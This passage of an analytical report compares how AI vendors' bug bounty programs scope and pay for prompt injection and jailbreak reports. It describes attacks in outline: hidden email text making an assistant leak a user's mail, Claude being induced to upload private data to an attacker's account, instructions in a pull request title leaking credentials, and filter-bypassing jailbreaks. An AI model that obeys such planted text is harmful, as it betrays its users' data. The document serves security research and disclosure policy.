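For jailbreaking, where p is 3/11 and n is 11, the formula gives 33% plus or minus 23 percentage points, so vendors could be accepting jailbreaks in about 10% to 57% of mentions. For prompt injection, the range is 45% to 88%. Because the two ranges overlap, the table is only modest evidence that vendors in general treat prompt injection more favorably than jailbreaking.

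The share of favorable mentions is uncertain because the counts are small. All nine mentions of data access are favorable, but the interval still runs from 70% to 100%. For hallucination, one of seven mentions is favorable, and the interval runs from 3% to 51%.

The claim that vendors favor flaws defined by a broken security property is better supported than any ranking of individual weaknesses. The interval for system flaws as a group is 76% to 97%, which does not overlap with the interval of 37% to 63% for feature flaws.

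All these intervals assume that the mentions are independent and randomly sampled, and neither is true. Piao and colleagues took their vendors from Gartner's product lists. One vendor can supply several mentions, so a single permissive company can raise several rates. The uncertainty about the wider industry is probably larger than the intervals show.

The researchers read all 48 policies, so sampling error doesn't matter to someone interested only in those policies. But companies revise their rules, and a single revision can change the figures considerably. If one vendor moved jailbreaking from out of scope to in scope, the in-scope rate for jailbreaking would rise from 27% to 36%. A similar change for hallucination would double its rate.

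### Reasons for turning reports away

Some policies explain their exclusions. Piao and colleagues counted five main reasons:

| Reason | Count | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | Asana: "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected model behavior | 7 | Skyscanner: "an acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta: "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
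| Low risk | 4 | GitHub: "low risk as a security/usability tradeoff" |
| Cannot be patched | 2 | OpenAI: not vulnerabilities "that can be fixed directly" |

The counts add up to 26, compared with 46 out-of-scope mentions in the eligibility table, so many exclusions probably come without explanation. The study doesn't match reasons to individual exclusions, though.

Half of the objections concern impact or reproducibility, and a researcher can sometimes overcome these. Showing that an attack reaches someone else's data answers the objection about impact, and a record of repeated trials helps with the one about reproducibility. Four of the nine active supporters, the vendors most open to AI reports, make exceptions for excluded flaws that the reporter can reproduce or support with a strong proof of concept (a working demonstration).

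Better evidence helps much less when the vendor regards the behavior as normal. OpenAI's earlier rules covered a common case. ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the system. Executing a command there is an intended use of the product, but a researcher may mistake it for breaking into a server. OpenAI therefore asked anyone who claimed to have escaped the sandbox to include the output of a command that identifies the operating system. The rules also showed what that output looks like inside the sandbox, so that researchers could check before reporting.

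When GitHub excludes a behavior as low-risk, it knows about the behavior and has decided that preventing it would make the product less useful. A researcher could still argue that GitHub has underestimated the risk, but would need to show a consequence the company had not considered.

Only two vendors said that they could not patch the flaw. One was OpenAI, whose products reach far more people than most others in the sample. The low number is surprising, given how hard AI flaws are to repair. Vendors may prefer to say that a flaw has no impact rather than admit that they can't repair it.

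OpenAI has since turned several of these objections into conditions for payment. Under its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, an attack that hijacks a user's agent through planted text must work at least 50% of the time. Reports of other harmful actions by its agents must show "plausible and material harm." OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps," so a researcher who finds a real problem with no obvious fix may earn nothing.

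### What AI flaws pay compared with other flaws

Most vendors that publish rewards for AI flaws use the same price list for them as for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found usable information at 33 bug bounty programs. They excluded private programs and those that don't accept AI reports.

| Pricing of AI flaws | Programs |
|---|---|
| Same as other flaws | 20 |
| Higher than most other flaws of similar severity | 9 |
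| Lower than other flaws | 4 |

A vendor that lists the same rewards for AI flaws and conventional ones may still pay less for the AI flaws. Rewards usually depend on severity, and a vendor can rate an AI flaw as less severe than a conventional one with similar effects. If a policy pays $5,000 for any high-severity report, a researcher whose prompt injection the vendor rates as low severity would not receive that amount. The study covers published rewards, not the severity ratings that vendors assign to actual reports.

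The nine vendors that offer higher rewards often classify their AI products as "core assets", so the higher reward may reflect the product's importance more than the nature of the flaw. At such a company, an ordinary web bug in the AI assistant might earn as much as an attack on the model. None of the nine pays more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one.

Piao and colleagues suggest that the other four may offer lower bounties because they think AI flaws do less damage or because researchers find those flaws more easily. Both reasons would make commercial sense. For example, a company doesn't need to offer $20,000 for a flaw that hundreds of people find by typing into a chat window.

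Some active supporters explain how they set ratings or payments. Four have severity scales specific to AI. Google assesses a problem's impact and probability separately and describes how to work out each. Meta lists factors that reduce a payment, such as an attack yielding only limited internal access.

### OpenAI's safety and security rewards

OpenAI now runs separate programs for safety and security, with very different top rewards. It pays up to $7,500 for a safety report, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which describes the program's rules on Bugcrowd. To earn the maximum, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to address it. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives the same maximum. OpenAI's launch announcement does not give an amount.

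OpenAI's security program now pays much more than it used to. OpenAI raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). On November 2, 2026, it increased the ordinary rewards and added bonuses. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or OpenAI's platform for developers can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The maximum base reward for exceptional critical findings is still $100,000.

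The figure of $172,000 comes from multiplying that base by three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the multipliers as 1.30 for a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, plus a bonus for a researcher at the top level of the loyalty program. The total implies that the loyalty multiplier is also 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

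Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that this sum is OpenAI's illustration of the new rules, and that the company has not paid it to anyone. OpenAI also gives the example of an attack that takes over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for this would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which matches the new $30,000 base with the same three bonuses.

When the safety program opened in March 2026, its maximum award was $7,500, slightly more than the $6,500 that the one-click account takeover would have earned then, but far less than the rare $100,000 award. Since security rewards increased in November, a critical security flaw can earn four times the $7,500 safety maximum before any bonuses. Coverage of the increase describes only the security program, so the $7,500 figure dates from March and OpenAI may have changed it since.

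Rewards influence what skilled people choose to study. If safety reports continue to earn so much less than security reports, a researcher who could work on either will have a strong financial reason to look for account takeovers. There are reasonable arguments for the lower rewards, since a report of harmful behavior may only add one example to a problem that needs long research, and vendors may fear a flood of trivial submissions. OpenAI does pay more for one kind of safety finding that it particularly wants, offering $50,000 in a private program for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards (OpenAI, 2026).

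The choice of program can therefore make a large difference to the reward. OpenAI's safety program covers the hijacking of a user's agent, including to leak sensitive information. Its security program covers flaws that let people reach data or functions beyond their permissions. A victim whose private messages reach an attacker might see little difference. OpenAI can move reports between the programs depending on scope and ownership, so researchers can't be certain which maximum reward will apply.

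Typical payments are much smaller than any of these maximums. A few days after the safety program opened, Bugcrowd showed two rewarded reports with an average payment of $500, according to Quinn. The security program's average over the previous three months was $590.95. These averages don't establish that the programs paid about the same, because the first covers only two reports and the second predates the November increase. Serious findings could also earn modest sums under the old rates. Punto Informatico reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a vulnerability that let them read private chats. OpenAI applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a reward and promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement.

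## When does a prompt injection count as a vulnerability?

At most large AI vendors, a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability when it lets an attacker take someone else's data or act through someone else's account. If it only changes what the model writes, the vendor usually treats it as a content problem and pays nothing. The 71% eligibility rate that Piao and colleagues found for prompt injection doesn't reflect this distinction, since one policy can accept some injections and reject others.

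Suppose an attacker sends Maria an email containing white text on a white background. She doesn't see the text, but her AI assistant reads it along with the rest of her inbox and follows the instructions in it. Depending on what the attacker wrote, one of three things happens:

- (a) The assistant gives Maria a distorted summary, such as telling her that tomorrow's meeting is off.
- (b) The assistant shows her a link whose address contains text from her other emails. When she clicks it, her browser sends that text to the attacker's server.
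- (c) The assistant sends the text to the attacker itself, without Maria clicking anything.

All three occur because an assistant follows instructions in text it should only read, but Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would handle them differently.

### Google pays for effects on a victim

Google (2023) listed four kinds of prompt attack in its first criteria for AI reports. Two were in scope because they affect other people. One was an injection that the victim can't see and changes the victim's account or assets. The other was an injection into a tool whose output feeds decisions that directly affect users. If a Google tool screened job applications, for example, a CV with hidden instructions might qualify. Google also accepted reports of users extracting the developer's initial prompt, but only if it contained sensitive information. It excluded false or prohibited content that people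 generate in their own sessions.

These criteria did not clearly cover leaks like Maria's. An attacker who copies her emails doesn't change her account, so the first rule doesn't obviously apply. Google also accepted any bug that clearly met its general standards for a security or abuse issue. A leak would probably have qualified that way, but researchers had to work this out for themselves.

Google clarified its position in October 2025, when it announced a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program with a single set of rules and reward tables (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). The program took over the AI issues that Google had previously handled in its abuse program. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google defines an AI issue as a flaw in which interaction with a language model or other generative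 system is integral.

Google's program pays according to what the attacker achieves. The categories and maximums below come from two articles about its launch, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*.

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
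| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Gets a victim's information out without the victim's approval | $15,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google-branded site, where other users see it without a warning | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Obtains a model's parameters | $5,000 |
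| Access control bypass, unauthorized use, denial of service | Gets around limits on data or features, or stops other people from using the service | Below $5,000 |

Rewards also depend on the product. Google's flagship tier covers AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and less central Workspace applications. Most other AI integrations fall into a third tier. A rogue action earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. The maximum for data exfiltration is $15,000 in both the flagship and standard tiers and $10,000 in the third. Bonuses for report quality and novelty can raise the largest reward to $30,000.

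### Did Google exclude prompt injection?

Press reports on Google's new AI bounty program seem to contradict one another. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two prompt injections as examples of what Google wants reported. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* also lists injections that change a victim's account without the victim seeing them.

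Google treats a prompt injection that only makes Gemini write something odd as a content problem and excludes it from its reward program. According to a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Google doesn't consider a reward program the right format for "content-related issues". If the same technique unlocks a user's door, Google judges the report by that effect, and it qualifies as a rogue action.

This line differs slightly from the one between direct and indirect injection. An injection that someone types into their own session could still qualify if it gives them access to a feature they had no permission to use, and an indirect injection might not qualify if it only distorts a summary. The direct/indirect distinction is still a useful first guide, because an indirect injection normally has a victim other than the person who wrote it.

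Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback tool in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this tool records details Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behavior, such as the model version and the user's context. They also expect the fix to come from long-term training of the whole model. Reporting through the product makes sense for a strange summary, but a researcher who does so gives up any chance of a reward.

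A 2024 case shows how Google treated injections with limited effects before it opened the new program. Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer planted instructions in material that Gemini read in Google Workspace. When they asked Gemini to summarize one document in Google Drive, it followed instructions hidden in another document in a shared folder. They reported the problems they found in Gmail and Slides, and Google classified these as intended behavior, according to SC Media's *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say*.

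Google still considers indirect injection a risk. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes on behalf of the company's generative AI security team that it isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and that an attack may need no direct input from the user. If Google expects the underlying weakness to persist, it has a practical reason to pay only for reports of particular routes to harm, because it might otherwise have to pay for every new sentence that confuses Gemini.

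Google's AI program has paid $350,000, and the company's total for AI-related reports has reached $890,000, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. These figures don't show how much went to prompt injection. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the separate Chrome program now has reward categories for problems in AI features, so an injection against an AI feature in the browser may belong there.

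Researchers may soon see more of Google's decisions. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google promises to publish reports of bugs it has fixed, if they arrive on or after December 1, 2026 and earn $10,000 or more from its Google & Alphabet program. It is unclear from the post whether this includes the AI program. If it does, the $10,000 minimum would limit publication mostly to rogue actions and data exfiltration, since the other AI categories have lower maximum rewards, and researchers would learn little about the borderline cases.

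### Microsoft looks at clicks

Microsoft also starts from the effect of an injection, but the rating in its severity table for AI systems then depends on how much the victim has to do. As of June 2026, an injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no user interaction. If the victim has to click once or more, the rating is Important. Microsoft applies the same two ratings to adversarial examples with these effects.

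The table lists a third effect, in which the attacker only influences the model's output. A June 2026 copy of the table gives no severity for it, but the rest of Microsoft's rules suggest that it ranks low at best. Microsoft assesses content problems separately. It doesn't assign them a severity and decides only whether they are in scope for investigation, considering factors such as the depth of the response and the nature of the user's interaction.

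A distorted summary might still interest the staff who review content. Microsoft's "information integrity" content category covers false or misleading text "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding." Maria's summary is false and the attacker means to deceive her, but only she sees it, and the category seems better suited to political disinformation than to a false message about a meeting. Microsoft describes its categories as incomplete, so a report might be worth sending anyway.

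Severity decides whether a researcher gets paid. In the December 2024 version of its Copilot bounty rules, Microsoft paid only for Critical and Important flaws, with these rewards for inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection:

| Quality of the report | Critical | Important |
|---|---|---|
| High | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Medium | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Low | $12,000 | $4,000 |

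A well-written report of a one-click leak could therefore earn as much as a poor report of a zero-click leak. Microsoft asked for clear steps, in writing or on video, that its engineers could use to reproduce, understand and fix the problem quickly. It could pay more at its discretion. These figures are two years old and may have changed.

The 2024 rules also excluded injections that affect only the attacker or produce content that only the attacker sees, which is close to Google's exclusion for a user's own session. Microsoft typically did not pay for types of vulnerability for which it was "actively investigating broad mitigations," an exclusion that could matter more for prompt injection. Because vendors are looking for general defenses against prompt injection, Microsoft could have used this wording to decline many reports. However, it reviewed submissions case by case, and its severity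 table includes prompt injection, so it evidently did not reject the whole class.

Counting clicks makes sense because a victim can't avoid an attack that requires no action. In the email example, Maria might notice that the link looks strange and leave it alone. But the line between no interaction and some interaction can be unclear with an assistant. If Maria has to ask for a summary before the hidden text takes effect, she has done something, but she hasn't clicked anything suspicious. Microsoft's table gives "zero click" as an example of no interaction and "one or more clicks" as an example of some interaction, but it doesn't explain how to classify an ordinary request to the assistant. That classification could change the reward for a high-quality report by $18,000 under the 2024 rates.

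### OpenAI adds a success rate

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers injections that work at least 50% of the time and make a victim's agent take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. According to SecurityWeek, eligible products include those that act for users or read data with their permissions, such as the Atlas browser, Codex, Operator and Connectors (which link ChatGPT to outside services).

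OpenAI's announcement doesn't distinguish between zero-click and one-click attacks, so a leak that needs the victim to click a link could qualify as well as one the agent carries out itself, provided it works often enough. It is less clear whether the 50% threshold includes the victim's decision to click. OpenAI writes of hijacking the agent, so the threshold probably refers to how often the agent produces the malicious link. Counting clicks as well would make the result depend on the victim, and a researcher could hardly measure it.

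A prompt injection that only distorts a summary would probably not qualify under OpenAI's policy. The injection category requires a harmful action or a leak, though a researcher might argue that the false summary harmed the user. OpenAI also excludes ways around its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, including jailbreaks that only produce rude language. It could still consider the report under its provision for unlisted flaws.

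Researchers who test agents through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data) must also comply with the terms of any third parties involved, which can make a realistic demonstration harder. For example, a researcher may need another company's permission as well as OpenAI's to show that an email in that company's mail service can hijack ChatGPT.

### Anthropic leaves the term out

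Anthropic's public bounty policy, published on May 7, 2026, does not mention prompt injection. The program covers vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with model content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful text and hallucinations, and directs people to report those to a separate email address. An injection can fit either description, since it works through the model's response but may steal data through the surrounding software.

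Anthropic changed its classification of one prompt injection report. In 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger found that hidden instructions could make Claude read private user data, save it in the sandbox where Claude runs code, and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox could connect only to approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's developer API, so the attacker could supply his own API key and receive up to 30 megabytes per file. Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue. It later confirmed that data exfiltration flaws like this one were in scope, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

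That confirmation is the best available evidence of how Anthropic would treat Maria's two leaks, but it predates the current policy, which doesn't include the clarification. Anthropic could add one sentence accepting injections that steal another user's data, so that researchers wouldn't have to find a press report about an earlier dispute. The need is greater now that Anthropic has closed its separate unpaid disclosure program and sends all of those reports to the public bounty.

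Several rules in the policy affect injection reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before running a command, and Anthropic is working on a general fix for ways to bypass this request. It still welcomes reports of bypasses, but warns that it will probably close a report as a duplicate if the planned fix covers the bypass. In a mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code can change any file in the current folder, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, so an injection that relies on it may not qualify as a vulnerability.

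Payments can also be small. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. It generally treats flaws in GitHub Actions, an automation service for software projects, as less important unless they affect its core products. The researcher Aonan Guan tested an Anthropic tool that runs there and checks proposed code changes for security problems. He put instructions in the title of a proposed change, and Claude followed them and posted stolen credentials in a public comment. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100 in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. It also updated the tool's documentation. Guan received $500 from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and an undisclosed sum from Google for similar attacks on their agents.

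These payments support the view that vendors accept injections that steal something. They also show that a high severity rating doesn't guarantee a large reward. Under Microsoft's 2024 rates for Copilot, even a poorly written report of a Critical flaw would have earned $12,000.

### The same email in four programs

The table shows how each vendor's rules apply to the three versions of Maria's email. In the Google column, she uses an assistant in Gmail. Microsoft's amounts are from the 2024 Copilot rules, but a flaw in a related online service could fall under the separate Microsoft 365 program instead.

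| Effect | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Distorted summary | No reward; use product feedback | No reward likely; possible content review | Probably out of scope | Probably out of scope; email the model safety address |
| (b) Leak after a click | Probably in scope, up to $15,000 | Important, $4,000 to $12,000 | In scope if it works at least 50% of the time, up to $7,500 | Probably in scope, amount unclear |
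| (c) Leak with no click | In scope, up to $15,000 | Critical, $12,000 to $30,000 | In scope if it works at least 50% of the time, up to $7,500 | Probably in scope, amount unclear |

The one-click leak is the least certain entry for Google. Google's category for it covers information that leaves without the user's approval, and Maria chose to click. But she didn't knowingly approve sending her emails to a stranger, so the report should qualify unless Google reads "approval" very broadly. OpenAI might move a report of either leak to its security program, which has different rewards.

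Smaller programs, including Asana's, use a similar test. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for generative AI, asks whether an injection makes an application read, write or execute something without authorization. 0DIN's *Program Scope* classifies a flaw that affects only the model's output as a model flaw instead of an application flaw. An unauthorized read, such as either of Maria's leaks, earns $1,000 to $5,000.

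### When a false summary is the real harm

Judging injections by their effects helps vendors sort reports, but it works badly when the assistant's text itself causes the damage. Suppose hidden instructions make the assistant give Maria the wrong bank details in its summary of an invoice. She believes the summary and pays the attacker, even though no data has leaked and the assistant has taken no action in her account.

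Invoice fraud doesn't need AI, because an attacker can put false bank details in an email. A vendor could raise this as an objection, and Google's 2023 criteria excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. But the assistant can make the fraud more convincing. It might replace the correct details from a genuine invoice elsewhere in the inbox, so Maria would see the false number without opening the attacker's message. She may also trust her assistant more than an email from a stranger.

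Some of the rules could cover this case. Google's 2023 criteria accepted injections into tools whose responses inform decisions that directly affect victims. Under the 2025 program, the attack might earn up to $5,000 as context manipulation if it made a lasting change, such as planting the false details in the assistant's memory. A researcher who has found a way to distort a summary would benefit from testing for lasting effects before reporting it as a content problem.

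The test also overlooks injections that are harmless now but can become dangerous when the vendor gives the assistant new abilities. Rehberger's attack on Claude depended on a recent change that let Claude's code sandbox make network requests. Before that change, the same hidden instructions could have made Claude read a file, but not send it out by this route. A vendor that discards reports of injections that only influence output may lose early warning of which instructions its model tends to follow.

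Accepting all prompt injection reports would be expensive because almost any chatbot will sometimes follow planted text. Vendors could keep the reports without paying for them and use the examples to test each new feature before release. Google's feedback function might serve this purpose if the right staff see what people submit.

### Testing OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's success-rate requirement gives researchers a clear target, but a few trials can't show reliably whether an attack meets it. The announcement doesn't specify how many trials to run. Suppose OpenAI tests each attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. If every trial is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of acceptance is

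P(at least 5 successes) = Σ C(10, k) p^k (1 − p)^(10 − k), summed over k from 5 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten trials succeed. An attack that really works 40% of the time has a 0.37 probability of passing. One that works 60% of the time has a 0.17 probability of failing. Roughly one in three of the weaker attacks would therefore get through, and one in six of the stronger ones would not.

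More trials reduce both errors:

| Number of trials | Chance that a 40% attack passes | Chance that a 60% attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 17% |
| 20 | 24% | 13% |
| 50 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 3% | 2% |

Researchers can also improve their odds by choosing which results to submit. If someone runs three batches of ten trials with the 40% attack, there is a 75% chance that at least one reaches five successes. A fair report would include every batch, and OpenAI can guard against selective reporting by repeating the test itself.

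The 50% threshold is a poor measure of harm, even if success rates are measured perfectly. An attack that works 5% of the time falls below it, but would hijack about 5,000 assistants if emailed to 100,000 people whose assistants read the message. An attack that works 90% of the time but needs a message written for one particular person would meet the threshold and threaten far fewer people.

An attacker can also try the same person repeatedly. If an email works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of seven emails succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The attempts may not be independent, because a wording that fails once may fail every time. OpenAI's rule doesn't define what counts as one attempt, so a researcher might describe the seven emails as a single attack that meets the requirement, while OpenAI might test only one email and reject the report.

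The rule does make reports easier to check. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed once, a tester needs five trials if it works half the time, but 149 if it works 2% of the time. Checking a fix for an attack that rarely works also takes many trials, because a few failures would be likely even without the fix. A person working by hand would need hours to run 149 trials. A vendor with automated testing can run them with much less effort, so ease of checking is a weaker reason for the rule at a company like OpenAI.

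OpenAI could keep the benefit of a clear standard if the success rate affected the payment but not eligibility. Google already assesses impact and probability separately in its AI rules. Under such a scheme, an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, needs no click and works on any inbox could earn more than one that succeeds 60% of the time but has minor effects. Researchers would need to run more trials, but the vendor would learn about flaws that matter mainly because attackers can use them at scale.

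The choice of threshold will matter more as defenses improve. The Next Web reported that a review of 78 studies, published in January 2026, found success rates above 85% for attacks that adapt to a coding agent's defenses. Such attacks would easily meet OpenAI's requirement. In July, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that developers were getting much better at blocking injections in specific cases, though he considered complete prevention impossible. If typical success rates fall from 85% to 20%, users will be safer, but far fewer attacks will qualify for a reward under a fixed 50% rule.

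## Why are most jailbreaks out of scope, and which programs pay for them?

Vendors exclude most jailbreaks because a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own conversation, and blocking one prompt leaves others that work. Piao and colleagues found an eligibility rate of only 27% for jailbreaking. Anthropic and OpenAI make an exception for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer dangerous questions about biology. Their private programs pay up to $35,000 and $50,000 respectively for one.

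### Harm outside the user's session

Google explained its exclusion of jailbreaks in a 2024 post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. It wrote that a jailbreak typically affects the user's own session, which makes the impact hard to assess. Google also had trouble deciding which jailbreaks were duplicates, and thought a model might have infinitely many jailbreaks. It acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects."

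The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds for many reports. If someone persuades a chatbot to swear, only the person who asked for it sees the result. The argument fails when the user wants to use the answer to hurt someone else. If a jailbroken model helps a criminal write malware, the victims may never have used the chatbot, so a vendor that looks for victims only within the session will miss them.

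Vendors partly deal with this by excluding help the user could have got elsewhere. Google's 2023 criteria excluded harmful answers that were already available online. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information a search engine would easily find. Microsoft's content category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material covers only information "not readily available publicly."

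The comparison is sensible, since a jailbreak that yields only what a library book contains adds little danger. But even when every fact is public, a model can collect scattered facts, put them in order and correct a user's mistakes. Microsoft covers some of this help in a separate category for output that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters against dangerous cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon got around the filters, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their jailbreak report, it imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are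 Back with New Security Guardrails*).

The jailbreak itself may have been fairly harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, though the government lifted the controls on June 30. Even so, the jailbreak had consequences far beyond the session where it happened.

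### Can a vendor fix a jailbreak?

The rules of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty still reflect a version of the company's older argument that it can't fix model flaws directly. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that an eligible issue must have clear recommended steps or mitigations, and that OpenAI won't reward "requests for general product improvements." A researcher who finds a jailbreak can rarely offer such steps if the remedy is to retrain the model.

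However, many products also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. Anthropic did this after the Amazon report and says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The work took about two weeks, under unusual government pressure.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, whereas a good patch for conventional software usually leaves legitimate users unaffected. If Anthropic tightened its filters after every jailbreak report, the product would gradually become less useful. The company considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

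Whether Google's concern about an infinite supply of jailbreaks is justified depends on how much each repair covers. Suppose a model has 20 jailbreaks and an attacker finds one at random. If the vendor has fixed one of the 20, that fix has a 1 in 20 chance of stopping the attacker. With a million jailbreaks, fixing one would be almost worthless. But if one repair blocks a family of related prompts, the number of families matters more than the number of prompts, and a vendor might be able to block most of the families.

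There is some evidence that filters can block many attacks at once. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers learned from artificial examples based on written rules about what Claude may and may not discuss. Anthropic found that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The share of otherwise successful attacks that they stopped was therefore

1 − 4.4/86 = 95%

This result contradicts the claim that vendors can do nothing about jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that they should pay for individual reports. The improvement came from a large set of generated examples, which fits Google's view that content problems need long-term work on the whole model, using reports collected through its products. Individual reports can still help by revealing attacks that the generated examples missed. The Fable 5 repair, for instance, began with one report.

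### When are two jailbreaks the same?

Google normally rewards the first person to report a flaw. In ordinary software, two reports describe the same bug if they lead to the same faulty code. Two jailbreak prompts may share an idea but have no wording in common, and engineers have no faulty line of code to compare. If Google paid for both, people could earn money by rewording old prompts, but if it paid only for the first, someone with a different discovery might receive nothing.

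A vendor could treat two jailbreaks as duplicates if the fix for one also stops the other. Anthropic's public bounty applies a similar rule to conventional flaws, paying once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. With jailbreaks, though, researchers wouldn't learn whether they had earned a reward until the vendor made the fix, and a very broad fix could make unrelated discoveries look like duplicates.

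By the time Google published its reasons, it had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000 for them. About one in six led to a product change, similar to the rate in its other programs, so AI reports as a whole were no less useful than other reports. This rate doesn't show how many useful reports Google would get if it paid for jailbreaks, because a reward could attract far more submissions.

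Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws, hoping to learn how to rate their impact and identify duplicates. SecurityWeek reported that Google's October 2025 program still excluded jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty

Anthropic avoids several of these problems by deciding in advance what a successful jailbreak must do. Its program rewards universal jailbreaks, which researchers demonstrate by getting the model to answer a set of harmful questions. Staff can then compare the answers even when the prompts are very different.

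| Terms | Top reward | Subjects | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $15,000 | CBRN and cybersecurity | Safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released |
| 2025 | $25,000 | CBRN | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| March 2026 | $35,000 | Biological threats | The live classifiers on Anthropic's most advanced model |

When Anthropic announced the first version of the program, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. This may overstate how new the program was, since Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* says the company already rewarded invited researchers for finding safety issues in its released models. The program added early access to the next generation of safeguards, so that researchers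 could find weaknesses before the public did.

The next version tested protections that Anthropic was preparing for more capable models (Anthropic, 2025). It ended on May 18, 2025, and on May 22 Anthropic moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media or other public forums, if the jailbreaks produced information about biological threats.

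The program now runs continuously. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers can apply at any time, and Anthropic gives those it accepts the biological questions and free access to a version of the model for testing. They must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic said that running earlier versions by invitation let it give participants timely feedback. A closed program also helps keep the questions from circulating.

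Anthropic's payments depend on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. A jailbreak that gets a vague reply to every question might earn little. This is a reasonable way to estimate danger, because vague instructions are less useful to someone planning an attack. But Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric and decides at its sole discretion whether they contain enough harmful information, so researchers can't predict their payment as they could from a published reward table.

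The maximum reward has more than doubled since 2024, while the subjects covered have narrowed from CBRN weapons and cybersecurity to biology. Anthropic says jailbreaks could have more serious consequences as models become more capable, which would justify a higher reward. Better safeguards may also make jailbreaks take longer to find.

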